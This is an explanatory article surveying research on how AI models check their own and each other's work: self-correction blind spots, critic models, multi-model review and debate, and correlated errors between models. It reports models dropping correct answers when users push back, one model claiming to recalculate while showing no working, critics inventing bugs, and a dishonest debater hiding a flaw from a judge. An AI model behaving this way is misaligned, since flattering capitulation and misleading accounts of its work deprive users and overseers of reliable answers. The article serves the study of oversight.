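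On the trivial questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when the error was its own. Its blind spot score was therefore 1 − 0.427 ÷ 0.997, or 57%. A model scores zero if it corrects both kinds of error equally often, or if it corrects none of the errors in the user's message.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, none of them reasoning models. Researchers can't write part of the reply for most closed models, but Tsui could test two of Anthropic's. Averaged over the three sets, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

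A 64.5% blind spot means that a model corrects errors in its own replies 64.5% less often than errors in users' messages, not that it misses 64.5% of its own errors. In puzzles about keeping track of shuffled objects, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B corrected 99.6% of the errors in users' messages and 9.6% of those in its own replies, a blind spot of 90%. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had a smaller blind spot, 70%, but it corrected only 24.6% of the errors in users' messages and did no better than Qwen3-14B on its own replies, correcting 7.3%.

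Tsui's simplest remedy was to add the word "Wait" after the wrong answer and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from an error in its own reply 11.7% of the time. That rose to 86.8% with "Wait", slightly more than the 84.3% with its reasoning mode on. The model evidently already had most of the ability to correct itself. But all the answers in these three sets were wrong, so the 89.3% doesn't reflect any correct answers that "Wait" might lead a model to abandon.

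Tsui also tested models on errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These figures are a more useful guide than the 64.5% to how well a model can check its own work when it is presented as somebody else's. Models would often never have made the planted errors themselves. A model's own errors tend to come from problems it finds hard, so it is likely to miss many of them again, just as two checkers from the same population tend to miss the same hard errors.

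### Why the source of an error matters

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples models are trained on. People who write example answers rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. In the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hmm" that might signal a change of mind. In two large sets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other.

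Tsui then found a consistent difference in the internal activity of two small models, depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's reply. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for a user's error made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" barely changed this pattern, so it probably works in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a mathematical theory of the blind spot, but its proof of when "Wait" should work reaches the opposite of the condition stated in its theorem.

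Tsui's main test measured whether models correct themselves without being asked to check their work. Chen and colleagues planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's working and told the model to audit it. In other versions, they kept the same instruction but also repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, in the output of a calculator or in a block labelled as memory.

At least one of these labels made a significant difference in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 explicitly rejected the wrong claim in 53% of cases when it appeared only in the model's own working, and in 93% when a user's message repeated it. Llama-3.3-70B's rejection rate rose from 0% to 87% when the claim also appeared as a memory. Each combination had only 30 problems, so the individual figures are rough.

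The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. The labels therefore made them report more errors but did not necessarily improve their final answers. Reporting still matters in a challenge pass, because if the model silently replaces a wrong figure, someone may reuse the original from the working without knowing it is wrong.

The comparison favored the labels because repeating the wrong claim also singled it out. Chen and colleagues found that marking the repeated claim with brackets or tags accounted for part of the improvement, even without a change of role. A team checking new work doesn't know which claim to single out, and Tyen's models could not find the wrong one.

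*Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends having a model review its work in a fresh session, where the work arrives as outside input. Sumner had already done something similar during the translation of Bun, by having separate copies of Claude review the code. The recommendation is sensible, but the paper did not measure the blind spot directly, and Tsui's results for natural errors suggest that a fresh session will leave most of them uncorrected.

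### Dropping a correct answer

A model in ordinary use is often right the first time, so a second look can introduce errors as well as correct them. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. After each answer, they asked "Are you sure?" in one copy of the conversation and said "You are wrong!" in another. They offered no evidence either way.

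| Model | Right answers dropped after "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers corrected after "Are you sure?" | Right answers dropped after "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers corrected after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
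| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 (8%) | 12 of 127 (9%) | 14 of 73 (19%) | 18 of 127 (14%) |

After being asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 fell from 133 correct answers to 67. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled the question well but fell from 131 to 49 when told it was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro gained five correct answers after the question and lost three after being told it was wrong.

The break-even rule for challengers also applies when a model checks its own answers. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers it drops. At these rates, asking GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?" would improve its score only if more than 86% of its original answers were wrong. The threshold is 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 3 Pro. About 35% of Claude's original answers were wrong, so asking it produced a net gain of one correct answer.

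Saadat and Nemzer don't report whether the models had their reasoning modes on, and GPT-5.2 looked much steadier in another test. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) put models under pressure for several rounds. GPT-5.2 gave up a correct answer at some point on 76 questions and kept it throughout on 500, while Claude 4.5 gave one up on 347 and kept it throughout on 317. A team would be unwise to choose a model for its steadiness based on either test alone.

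The most damaging wording also varies between models. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested several kinds of pushback on a Qwen and a Llama model. A plain "Are you sure?" did more harm to Qwen than an appeal to authority or emotion, while Llama gave way most to emotion. Across all kinds of pushback, the two models dropped 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At those rates, pushback would raise accuracy only if more than three-quarters of their answers were wrong.

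Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to subtract the changes of answer that would have happened anyway. On 240 moral questions, "Are you sure?" was among the least effective of nine follow-up lines at changing answers, and stating the opposite opinion was far more effective. Opus 5 hardly changed its answers, and GPT-6 Astra changed its usual answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays, both after "Are you sure?" But Huang and Zhang did not treat any answer to these questions as correct, so a model that never changed its mind about anything would look just as steady.

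Six of the models also did an arithmetic task that had a correct answer. They had to follow two counters through many rounds of simple rules and decide whether one of them ended above or below a certain number. When a user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. The share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% without an objection to between 70% and 91% after most of the polite objections, and at least 85% of those replies ended with the correct answer. It gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones, with a difference of 65 percentage points when the user said "I don't think your answer is right".

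Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when a user confidently stated the opposite view, and usually showed no working. In one case, it calculated that a counter ended at 93, when the true value was 87, and so still correctly answered that the value was below 93.5. When the user said they were fairly confident it was above, Haiku said it was recalculating carefully, showed no working, and changed its result to 94.

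A score that counted only changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet correcting its mistakes from Haiku giving in when challenged. Most of the models ran with little or no reasoning in these tests, so they may do better in normal use.

Keeping the working in front of the model can also help. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet 4.6's answers with full working, either correct or with an error planted in one round. When a user then expressed doubt, the model corrected the flawed version in 57% or 38% of replies, depending on the wording, and abandoned the correct version in only 6% or 4%. However, the model was more likely to keep a wrong answer when it saw the flawed working than when it saw the answer alone. When they tried new problems, it was no longer clear that correct working protected right answers.

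A better instruction than "Are you sure?" would ask the model for a specific error. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model not to assume the answer is either right or wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific factual mistake or fallacy. Just telling a model to think again is less promising. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models saw other models' answers before they could revise their own. Asking them to reason step by step or reflect first did not reliably prevent harmful changes while keeping the useful ones.

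### Training a model to check its mathematics

Mathematics is a good subject for training self-correction because a computer can often check the final answer against a known one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and receives a reward when its answer is correct. It still earns the reward if it makes a mistake and then corrects it, so training can make self-correction more common. Tsui argues that this is why reasoning models have little or no blind spot, whereas models that learned mainly from polished answers have a large one.

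A model can also learn the habit by imitation. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76% on average. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of rechecking its work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained the larger Llama-3.3-70B on 600,000 examples of reasoning. That model's blind spot on the school mathematics problems fell from 69% to −3%, so it recovered from its own errors slightly more often than from a user's.

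A model can lose most of its blind spot for its own errors and still fail to correct most errors. On the set of errors that language models had actually made, Tsui's retrained Llama reached the right answer 23% of the time when the error was in its own reply and 30% when it was in the user's message, a much smaller gap than before retraining.

The gains from reinforcement learning depend on the test that decides which answers earn a reward. Saunders and colleagues warned that if people don't check a model's work carefully, the model may learn to produce answers that look good but contain the kinds of flaw people overlook. A model's checks of its own work could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, 40 of them sound, and a grader accepts all 40 and a quarter of the 60 flawed ones. The grader then rewards 55 proofs, of which 15 (27%) are wrong. The model learns from those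 15 that their flaws are acceptable. If the grader accepted only one flawed proof in 50, about 3% of the rewarded proofs would be wrong.

Such a grader is much harder to build for proofs than for the problems in Tsui's tests, which each had a final answer to check. A proof can reach a true conclusion through an invalid step, so checking the last line isn't enough. For a proof in ordinary prose, the reward has to come from people or from another model, and both will miss some errors. If the model writes the proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one she wanted to prove.

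## Does a second AI model catch more?

A second AI model can catch errors that the first one missed, but it can also introduce errors into correct work. It helps most when it is at least as capable as the first model and has to support its objections with evidence. Models that discuss a question before answering usually do no better than a simple vote that uses the same amount of computation. A reviewer from another developer sometimes finds different errors, but researchers have not shown that using a different developer's model matters more than how capable the reviewer is.

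### CriticGPT

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, an early critic model based on GPT-4, to find faults in ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors produced most of the training data. They took a program by ChatGPT, planted a subtle bug in it and described the bug. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critics' comments on the program, and the training rewarded comments like those they rated highly. When a program contained no planted bug, raters agreed less about which comments were best.

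The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews. Some contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved, and better human reviewers surely exist.

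The researchers also used bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own. Raters preferred the model's comments on these bugs to a person's in 63% of cases, compared with more than 80% for planted bugs. ChatGPT's own bugs are a weak test of whether a critic can find what people miss, because the researchers collected them from programs in which a person had already noticed a clear fault.

The critics also reported far more non-existent bugs and trivial complaints than people did, although CriticGPT reported fewer than ChatGPT. The more claims a critic made, the more likely it was both to mention the real bug and to invent one. McAleese and colleagues found a way to adjust this balance, but didn't know which setting would be best for training other models.

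Some contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often deleted comments and less often added any, so they were mainly judging CriticGPT's objections, as the manager judged the insurance challenger's. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than reviews by people working alone.

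CriticGPT also found faults in ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of the answers it checked had nothing to do with code. When it reported a problem, the researchers showed its comment to a person, who marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without CriticGPT, a second contractor marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers as severely. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and reading a criticism may itself lower someone's rating.

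General-purpose models can now do this kind of work without special training as critics. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on 116 programs written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, instructing it to find and correct any bugs by reading alone. Claude repaired 26 of the 33 programs that had failed their tests and broke 5 of the 83 that had passed. CriticGPT only commented on code, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much critics have improved.

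### Adversarial Review

If a reviewer can report problems that don't exist, another model could check the review before anyone acts on it. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a protocol based on this idea, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. An author model writes a program, and a reviewer either approves it or lists bugs. A critic then reads the program and the review, and lists the reported bugs it considers false and any real ones the reviewer missed. The reviewer replies, and the two continue until they agree or have had five exchanges.

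The program stays fixed during this discussion, so both models are always arguing about the same code. When the discussion ends, the author revises the program, and the reviewer and a new critic start again on the new version. The process stops when the two agree at once that they can find no faults.

Qiu and Gill compared the protocol with five simpler methods on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. In Self-Refine, the model that wrote the code criticises and revises it. In MARS, an earlier system, three models review the code separately and another model combines their reviews.

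| Method | Models | Passed, of 105 tasks | Passed, of the 57 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

One or two ordinary reviewers made almost no difference. The full protocol did best, but its lead over MARS is only about five tasks, four of them in the hard group. A model may write a different program each time it attempts a task, so a lead that small could be luck. The lead may be even smaller, because in the paper's text MARS scores 85% and solves 43 hard tasks, which would put it about two tasks behind overall and level on the hard ones.

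The comparison also doesn't isolate the critic's contribution. With one or two reviewers, the author revised its program only once, while Adversarial Review allowed further revisions until the reviewer and critic were satisfied. Some of the ten-task gain over a single reviewer may therefore come from the extra revisions. Testing repeated reviews without a critic would have helped settle this.

On a larger test of 500 real problems from public software projects, the protocol solved 75.2%, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for Claude without a review procedure. The protocol used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the word fragments models read and write) as Claude without review.

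Two of these problems show how the discussion can help or harm. In one, a plotting program lost its settings whenever a user cleared a chart. The other two methods restored the settings after they were deleted, and the reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake at first. The critic pointed out that the program shouldn't have deleted them, and only the resulting fix passed the tests. In the other problem, the reviewer raised the case of a user calling a function in a way the task hadn't mentioned. The critic didn't object, the author rewrote code it should have left alone, and the program failed, although the simple version without review had solved the problem.

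### False consensus

The protocol that came first at writing code initially came last at reviewing it. Qiu and Gill gave four methods 100 real pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, and asked them only for comments. Another AI model matched these comments with those of the human reviewers. The score was F1, which combines detection rate and precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

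The friend who checked the holiday bookings would score 0.73, based on a precision of 4 in 6 and a detection rate of 4 in 5. A reviewer can't get a high score by objecting to everything or by making one safe objection. Adversarial Review scored 0.457, lower than a single reviewer (0.495), MARS (0.501) and two separate reviewers (0.503).

Qiu and Gill found two causes for the protocol's poor results in code review. In one review, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three doubtful ones. The critic accepted them all and added another doubtful one, and the scoring model marked three of the five comments as fabricated. In the coding test, a baseless objection did harm only if the author made the program worse in response. In code review, every comment counted towards the score, which may be why the same protocol did much worse there.

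The other cause was that the critic could withdraw a correct objection. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed was a real bug. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic then withdrew its objection, and the final review didn't mention the bug. MARS, in which the reviewers never talk to each other, caught it.

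Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, meaning that the models agree because of pressure from the discussion rather than evidence. Someone who saw only the final review would think that two models had independently approved the change. The critic had found and reported the bug, so detection was not the problem.

To fix this, they changed the instructions. The critic could now agree, disagree and cite code that contradicted the reviewer, or raise a concern without such code. In the third case, the reviewer could no longer dismiss the concern with a confident reply and had to cite code that either confirmed the bug or ruled it out. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of any method, with the same number of models.

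This is good evidence that a protocol's wording matters, but weaker evidence that the revised protocol is the best of the four. Qiu and Gill wrote the new rules after studying failures on this benchmark, and they don't report a similar revision for the other methods. The score also measures agreement with the human reviewers, so a valid comment about a bug they missed counts as a mistake.

False consensus also affects models without assigned roles. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had groups of copies of the same small model exchange answers and reasons. In the worst configuration, the models adopted the majority's answer 85.5% of the time. In another, the final vote discarded so many correct answers that accuracy was 32.3 percentage points lower than if the group had kept a correct answer whenever a member produced one.

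Hiding the first model's conclusion is another way to prevent deference. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), two models proposed quotations for and against a claim, and an ordinary program checked that the quotations were genuine. An auditor model then judged what each quotation showed, without knowing which model had proposed it or which side it was meant to support. A quotation counted only if the auditor's reading matched the proposer's, and the program calculated the verdict from those that remained.

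The auditor had no other answer to defer to, but the system gave no verdict on almost half of the 300 claims, so on its own it was right on at most 164. A single small model was right on 186, and replacing its verdicts with the system's wherever the system reached one raised that to 195. Requiring a genuine quotation also has a limit, which Pavlíček and colleagues note in a related system: a program can check that the quoted words are in the source, but not that they mean what a model claims.

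### Debate or a vote?

Pavlíček and colleagues also tried simply asking the small model the same question five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority answer. The majority answer was right on 196 claims, one more than the model got right with the elaborate procedure, at a similar cost.

Researchers have made the same comparison for debate among models. Usually, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, revise their own, and vote after a few rounds. The result is generally more accurate than a single answer from one model, but so is a vote without discussion. It is therefore more useful to compare debate with a vote that uses as many answers or as much computing.

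Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with voting on seven sets of questions, with five copies of a model in each group. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a single model averaged 72.1%, the best of nine forms of debate 73.8%, and a simple vote 76.9%. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting also took less computation, because it used only the answers the models gave before any discussion. However, debate beat voting on several of the question sets.

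Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which each participant shifts towards the answers it reads. Suppose five models each have a 60% chance of being right. On average, 60% of the answers they read will also be right, so their average chance of being right stays at 60%. Discussion can move a particular group towards or away from the truth, but the expected result doesn't change, which makes the process a martingale. A majority vote, by contrast, raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 68% on a question with two possible answers, if the models' errors are independent.

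The proof assumes that a correct answer is no more convincing than a wrong one. People who favour debate expect correct answers to be more convincing, because they think a sound argument is easier to defend. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found some support for this view in more than 5,500 runs with 23 small open models. During debates, models corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and abandoned a right one in 4.0%, so the discussion favoured correct answers.

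Even so, debate did no better than voting. Three models that debated for three rounds averaged 84.4% on four kinds of question, compared with 84.8% for a vote among nine separate answers and 80.4% for one answer. Debate and voting generated the same number of answers, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens because the models read one another's work. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange.

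The reading is expensive in another way if a model has a fixed amount of space for everything it reads and writes. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, describe the space left for reasoning as

space for reasoning = total space − question − overhead − (number of models − 1) × message length

If each model has 4,000 tokens in total, uses 200 for the question and overhead, and reads a 500-token message from every other model, then a model in a group of three has 2,800 tokens left for reasoning. In a group of eight, it has only 300, which may be too few to finish a calculation. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of token limit and group size. The gap was largest when the limit was tight and almost disappeared when tokens were plentiful.

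A shortage of space can also make debate look worse than it is. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, some discussions grew so long that models ran out of room and returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Debate appeared to trail voting by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 points after the researchers gave the affected models more space. Other negative results could have the same flaw if nobody checked for empty answers.

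A few studies favour debate. *MADIAVE* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to infer product details that a listing doesn't state. Two copies of the model debating over five rounds, ten calls in total, reached 87.91%. Voting with ten calls reached 86.69%, and a single answer 85.68%. But five copies debating over two rounds, also ten calls, reached only 86.15%, so whether debate beat voting depended on how the calls were divided. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found debate slightly ahead on average, though many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

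According to Nguyen and colleagues, Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) found that debate did better when each model had its own space instead of sharing a total. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a workshop study, possibly the same one, in which debate scored 1.3 points higher for the same computing time, which is within the margin of uncertainty.

On this evidence, voting is a better first step than discussion for a question with a short, definite answer. It is simpler, usually cheaper to run and about as accurate. Most of these studies used small models, so the largest models might gain more from discussion. Voting is less useful for a long report or a business plan, because two good versions will seldom match word for word.

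### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the other kind of debate, in which two models argue and a judge decides between them. Researchers now study it as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't assess alone. A vote among models can't replace it, because the aim is to help the judge reach a sound decision, not to get a better answer from the models.

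Experiments suggest that debate can help a judge who lacks information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with multiple-choice questions about short stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program checked that each quotation was genuine. As McAleese and colleagues report, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This is encouraging because greater persuasiveness could equally have helped the debater with the wrong answer.

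Ferreira and colleagues note that debate before a judge has succeeded most clearly in tests like this, where the debaters know something the judge doesn't. A genuine quotation gives the judge a piece of the missing story. But someone who has to approve a program or a proof usually has the whole text and can't follow it. McAleese and colleagues call the story questions a toy setting, valuable for early research but far from realistic work.

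The main danger is an argument too long or tangled for anyone to check. Suppose one model uses a 300-step calculation to argue that a bridge is safe, and one of the steps is wrong. Its opponent correctly concludes from many similar bridges that the result is too good, but can't find the faulty step. It challenges one step after another, and each turns out to be sound. The judge sees these objections keep failing and will probably side with the first model.

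The judge can't solve this by trusting a debater who says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound calculation. Debate works only if the honest side can back its doubt with a specific fault that the judge can check. Saunders and colleagues' critic models had trouble doing this. CriticGPT's tests don't settle whether a model can do it, because they used short programs and didn't examine bugs spread over many lines.

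The story experiments largely avoid this problem because a short quotation can settle many of the disputes. A better test would give the dishonest debater a long argument with a hidden flaw and measure how often the honest debater could identify the flaw.

Judges can also fail in simpler ways. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which AI judges favoured debaters built on the judges' own model. They also describe a system in which an AI moderator without special training tended to give neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive.

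### The same model or a different one

A developer who wants a second look at code that Claude wrote can give it to a fresh copy of Claude or to another company's model. The other company's model was trained differently, so it might notice errors that every copy of Claude would miss. But it might be a worse reviewer, or misunderstand what Claude was trying to do.

Xiang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each write programs for the same 116 contest problems, then review their own programs and each other's. The reviewer had to return a complete program, which could be the original if it found nothing wrong.

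| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs repaired | Working programs broken | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

Claude was the better reviewer of both its own programs and GPT-5.5's, so a different model is not always the better choice. Claude was also the stronger writer. Before any review, its programs passed 91.4% of the time, compared with 71.6% for GPT-5.5's. On Claude's programs, a fresh copy of Claude had a statistically significant advantage over GPT-5.5 as a reviewer.

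GPT-5.5 did harm mainly by rewriting code that already worked. In one case, it replaced a correct method for finding a running median with a more elaborate one that failed. By the break-even rule, its review of Claude's programs would have improved the results overall only if more than 29% of the programs had been faulty, but fewer than 9% were. The researchers suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether to change anything.

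A team free to choose either model would do best to use Claude alone, without a review. Claude alone passed more tests than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost ($0.23 a task instead of $0.44). In at least one of the 26 repairs, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing software from reading the program, so the repair didn't correct any reasoning.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) examined which errors AI reviewers found in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts for talks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, according to Song's records, and each contained five planted errors. In the main comparison, one review by a fresh copy of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude together found 64, or 42.7%.

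GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as the two copies of Claude together, and the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The mixed pair's advantage over two copies of Claude could therefore come from adding a better reviewer, whoever made it. A cheaper model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than a fresh copy of Claude, although it too came from another developer.

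The two models did have different strengths. The fresh copy of Claude had a higher F1 score on programs (0.41 against 0.37), while GPT-5.4 had a much higher one on tutorials (0.42 against 0.25). But the comparison may have been unfair to Claude. The planted errors and their descriptions were in Korean, and in one round, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English. The scoring relied partly on matching words, so it may have missed some errors that Claude correctly reported. The original output of the Claude reviews is also missing, and Song excluded one set of doubtful origin.

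By Song's rough count, about 9% of the false alarms from other companies' reviewer models came from gaps in the models' own knowledge. In most of these cases, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature didn't exist, perhaps because it hadn't appeared in the reviewer's training.

Pavlíček and colleagues kept more things constant in their fact-checking study, using the same evidence and procedure throughout and changing only the auditor, which could be larger or come from another family of models. When the system gave a verdict, it was right between 77% and 81% of the time. Neither a larger auditor nor one from another family made the verdicts more reliable, or made their errors less like those of the single model the auditor was meant to check.

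Pavlíček and colleagues also describe an experiment that paired fifteen models, with one model answering mathematical, knowledge and reasoning problems and another checking the answers. A checker's accuracy depended on how well it could solve the problems itself, and stronger writers' mistakes were much harder to catch. A team choosing a reviewer should therefore first find out how well each candidate does the original task, and consider which company developed it only when two candidates are about equally good.

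## Do people and AI models make the same mistakes?

People and AI models share many mistakes, but in a comparison on almost 4,000 questions, two models shared more mistakes with each other than either did with people. People can therefore correct some errors that a second model would miss. They seem to correct fewer after seeing the AI's suggestions, because they adopt some of its mistakes. Researchers have also tried to predict when to trust the person and when to trust the model, with almost no gain.

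### How often models give the same wrong answer

Two models that are usually right will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It covers 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on another.

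On the first leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both got a question wrong would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance. Real pairs did so about 60% of the time. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, real pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Two students working independently would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than the one-third expected from random choice, because one wrong answer is usually more tempting than the others. The 60% shows that a second model often repeats the first one's mistake, but not that models are more alike than people. Models do seem more alike than people on creative tasks. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

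Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. Pairs of accurate models also shared more, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew them, architecture and size. On the first leaderboard, pairs from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of about 5.5 points. Google's text-unicorn and a model from Writer, another company, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A team that picks a challenger from another company could therefore still get a near copy of the model it wants to check.

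Similar judgements between models also matter when several organisations use AI separately. Kim and colleagues had models rank job applicants for up to 20 imaginary firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would have got at least one interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any good recruiter would reject, but when one firm's model wrongly rejects an applicant, the next firm's model may make the same mistake.

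Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in another way. They looked at all of two models' answers and subtracted the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance:

CAPA = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong answer on a third of that 4%, so chance agreement is about 65.3%. If the models agree on 80% of the questions, their score is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are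 nearly undecided between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose differently.

Goel and colleagues found that, by this measure too, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. But CAPA treats every question as equally hard, so two models that miss the same questions only because almost everyone gets them wrong will get a high similarity score.

### Why accurate models share more of their mistakes

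Much of the trend probably comes from some questions being harder than others, which also makes people who work separately miss the same errors. As a model improves, questions that nearly every model gets wrong tend to make up a larger share of its remaining mistakes.

Errors in the answer key could add to the effect on leaderboards. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on an answer that is marked as a mistake. As a model makes fewer real errors, these cases make up a larger share of its apparent errors.

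Beaumaster and Schrater measured the effect with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each simulated player interpreted hints according to one of two conventions. Five language models read a record of the first two rounds of 250 games and had to work out which convention each player used. The table covers only players who had received a hint, because the models had no evidence about the others.

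| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies are wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All three would be wrong if their errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| Number of independent copies that would fail together as rarely | 1.64 | 1.11 |

A single copy of Opus 5.5 made about a third as many mistakes as a single copy of GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of Opus failed together more than half as often as three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. When one copy of Opus misread a player, three other copies all misread the same player 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Using three copies of Opus to check one another would have been little better than using one.

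Across the five models, counting players with and without hints, three copies of the same model failed together 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A statistical model that included only how hard each player was to read and each AI's accuracy predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times. Most of the overlap therefore came from some players being hard to read. But copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 66% more often than difficulty could explain, while copies of the two least accurate models showed no such excess. These are different models doing one unusual task, so the figures don't show that any model's mistakes became more alike as it improved.

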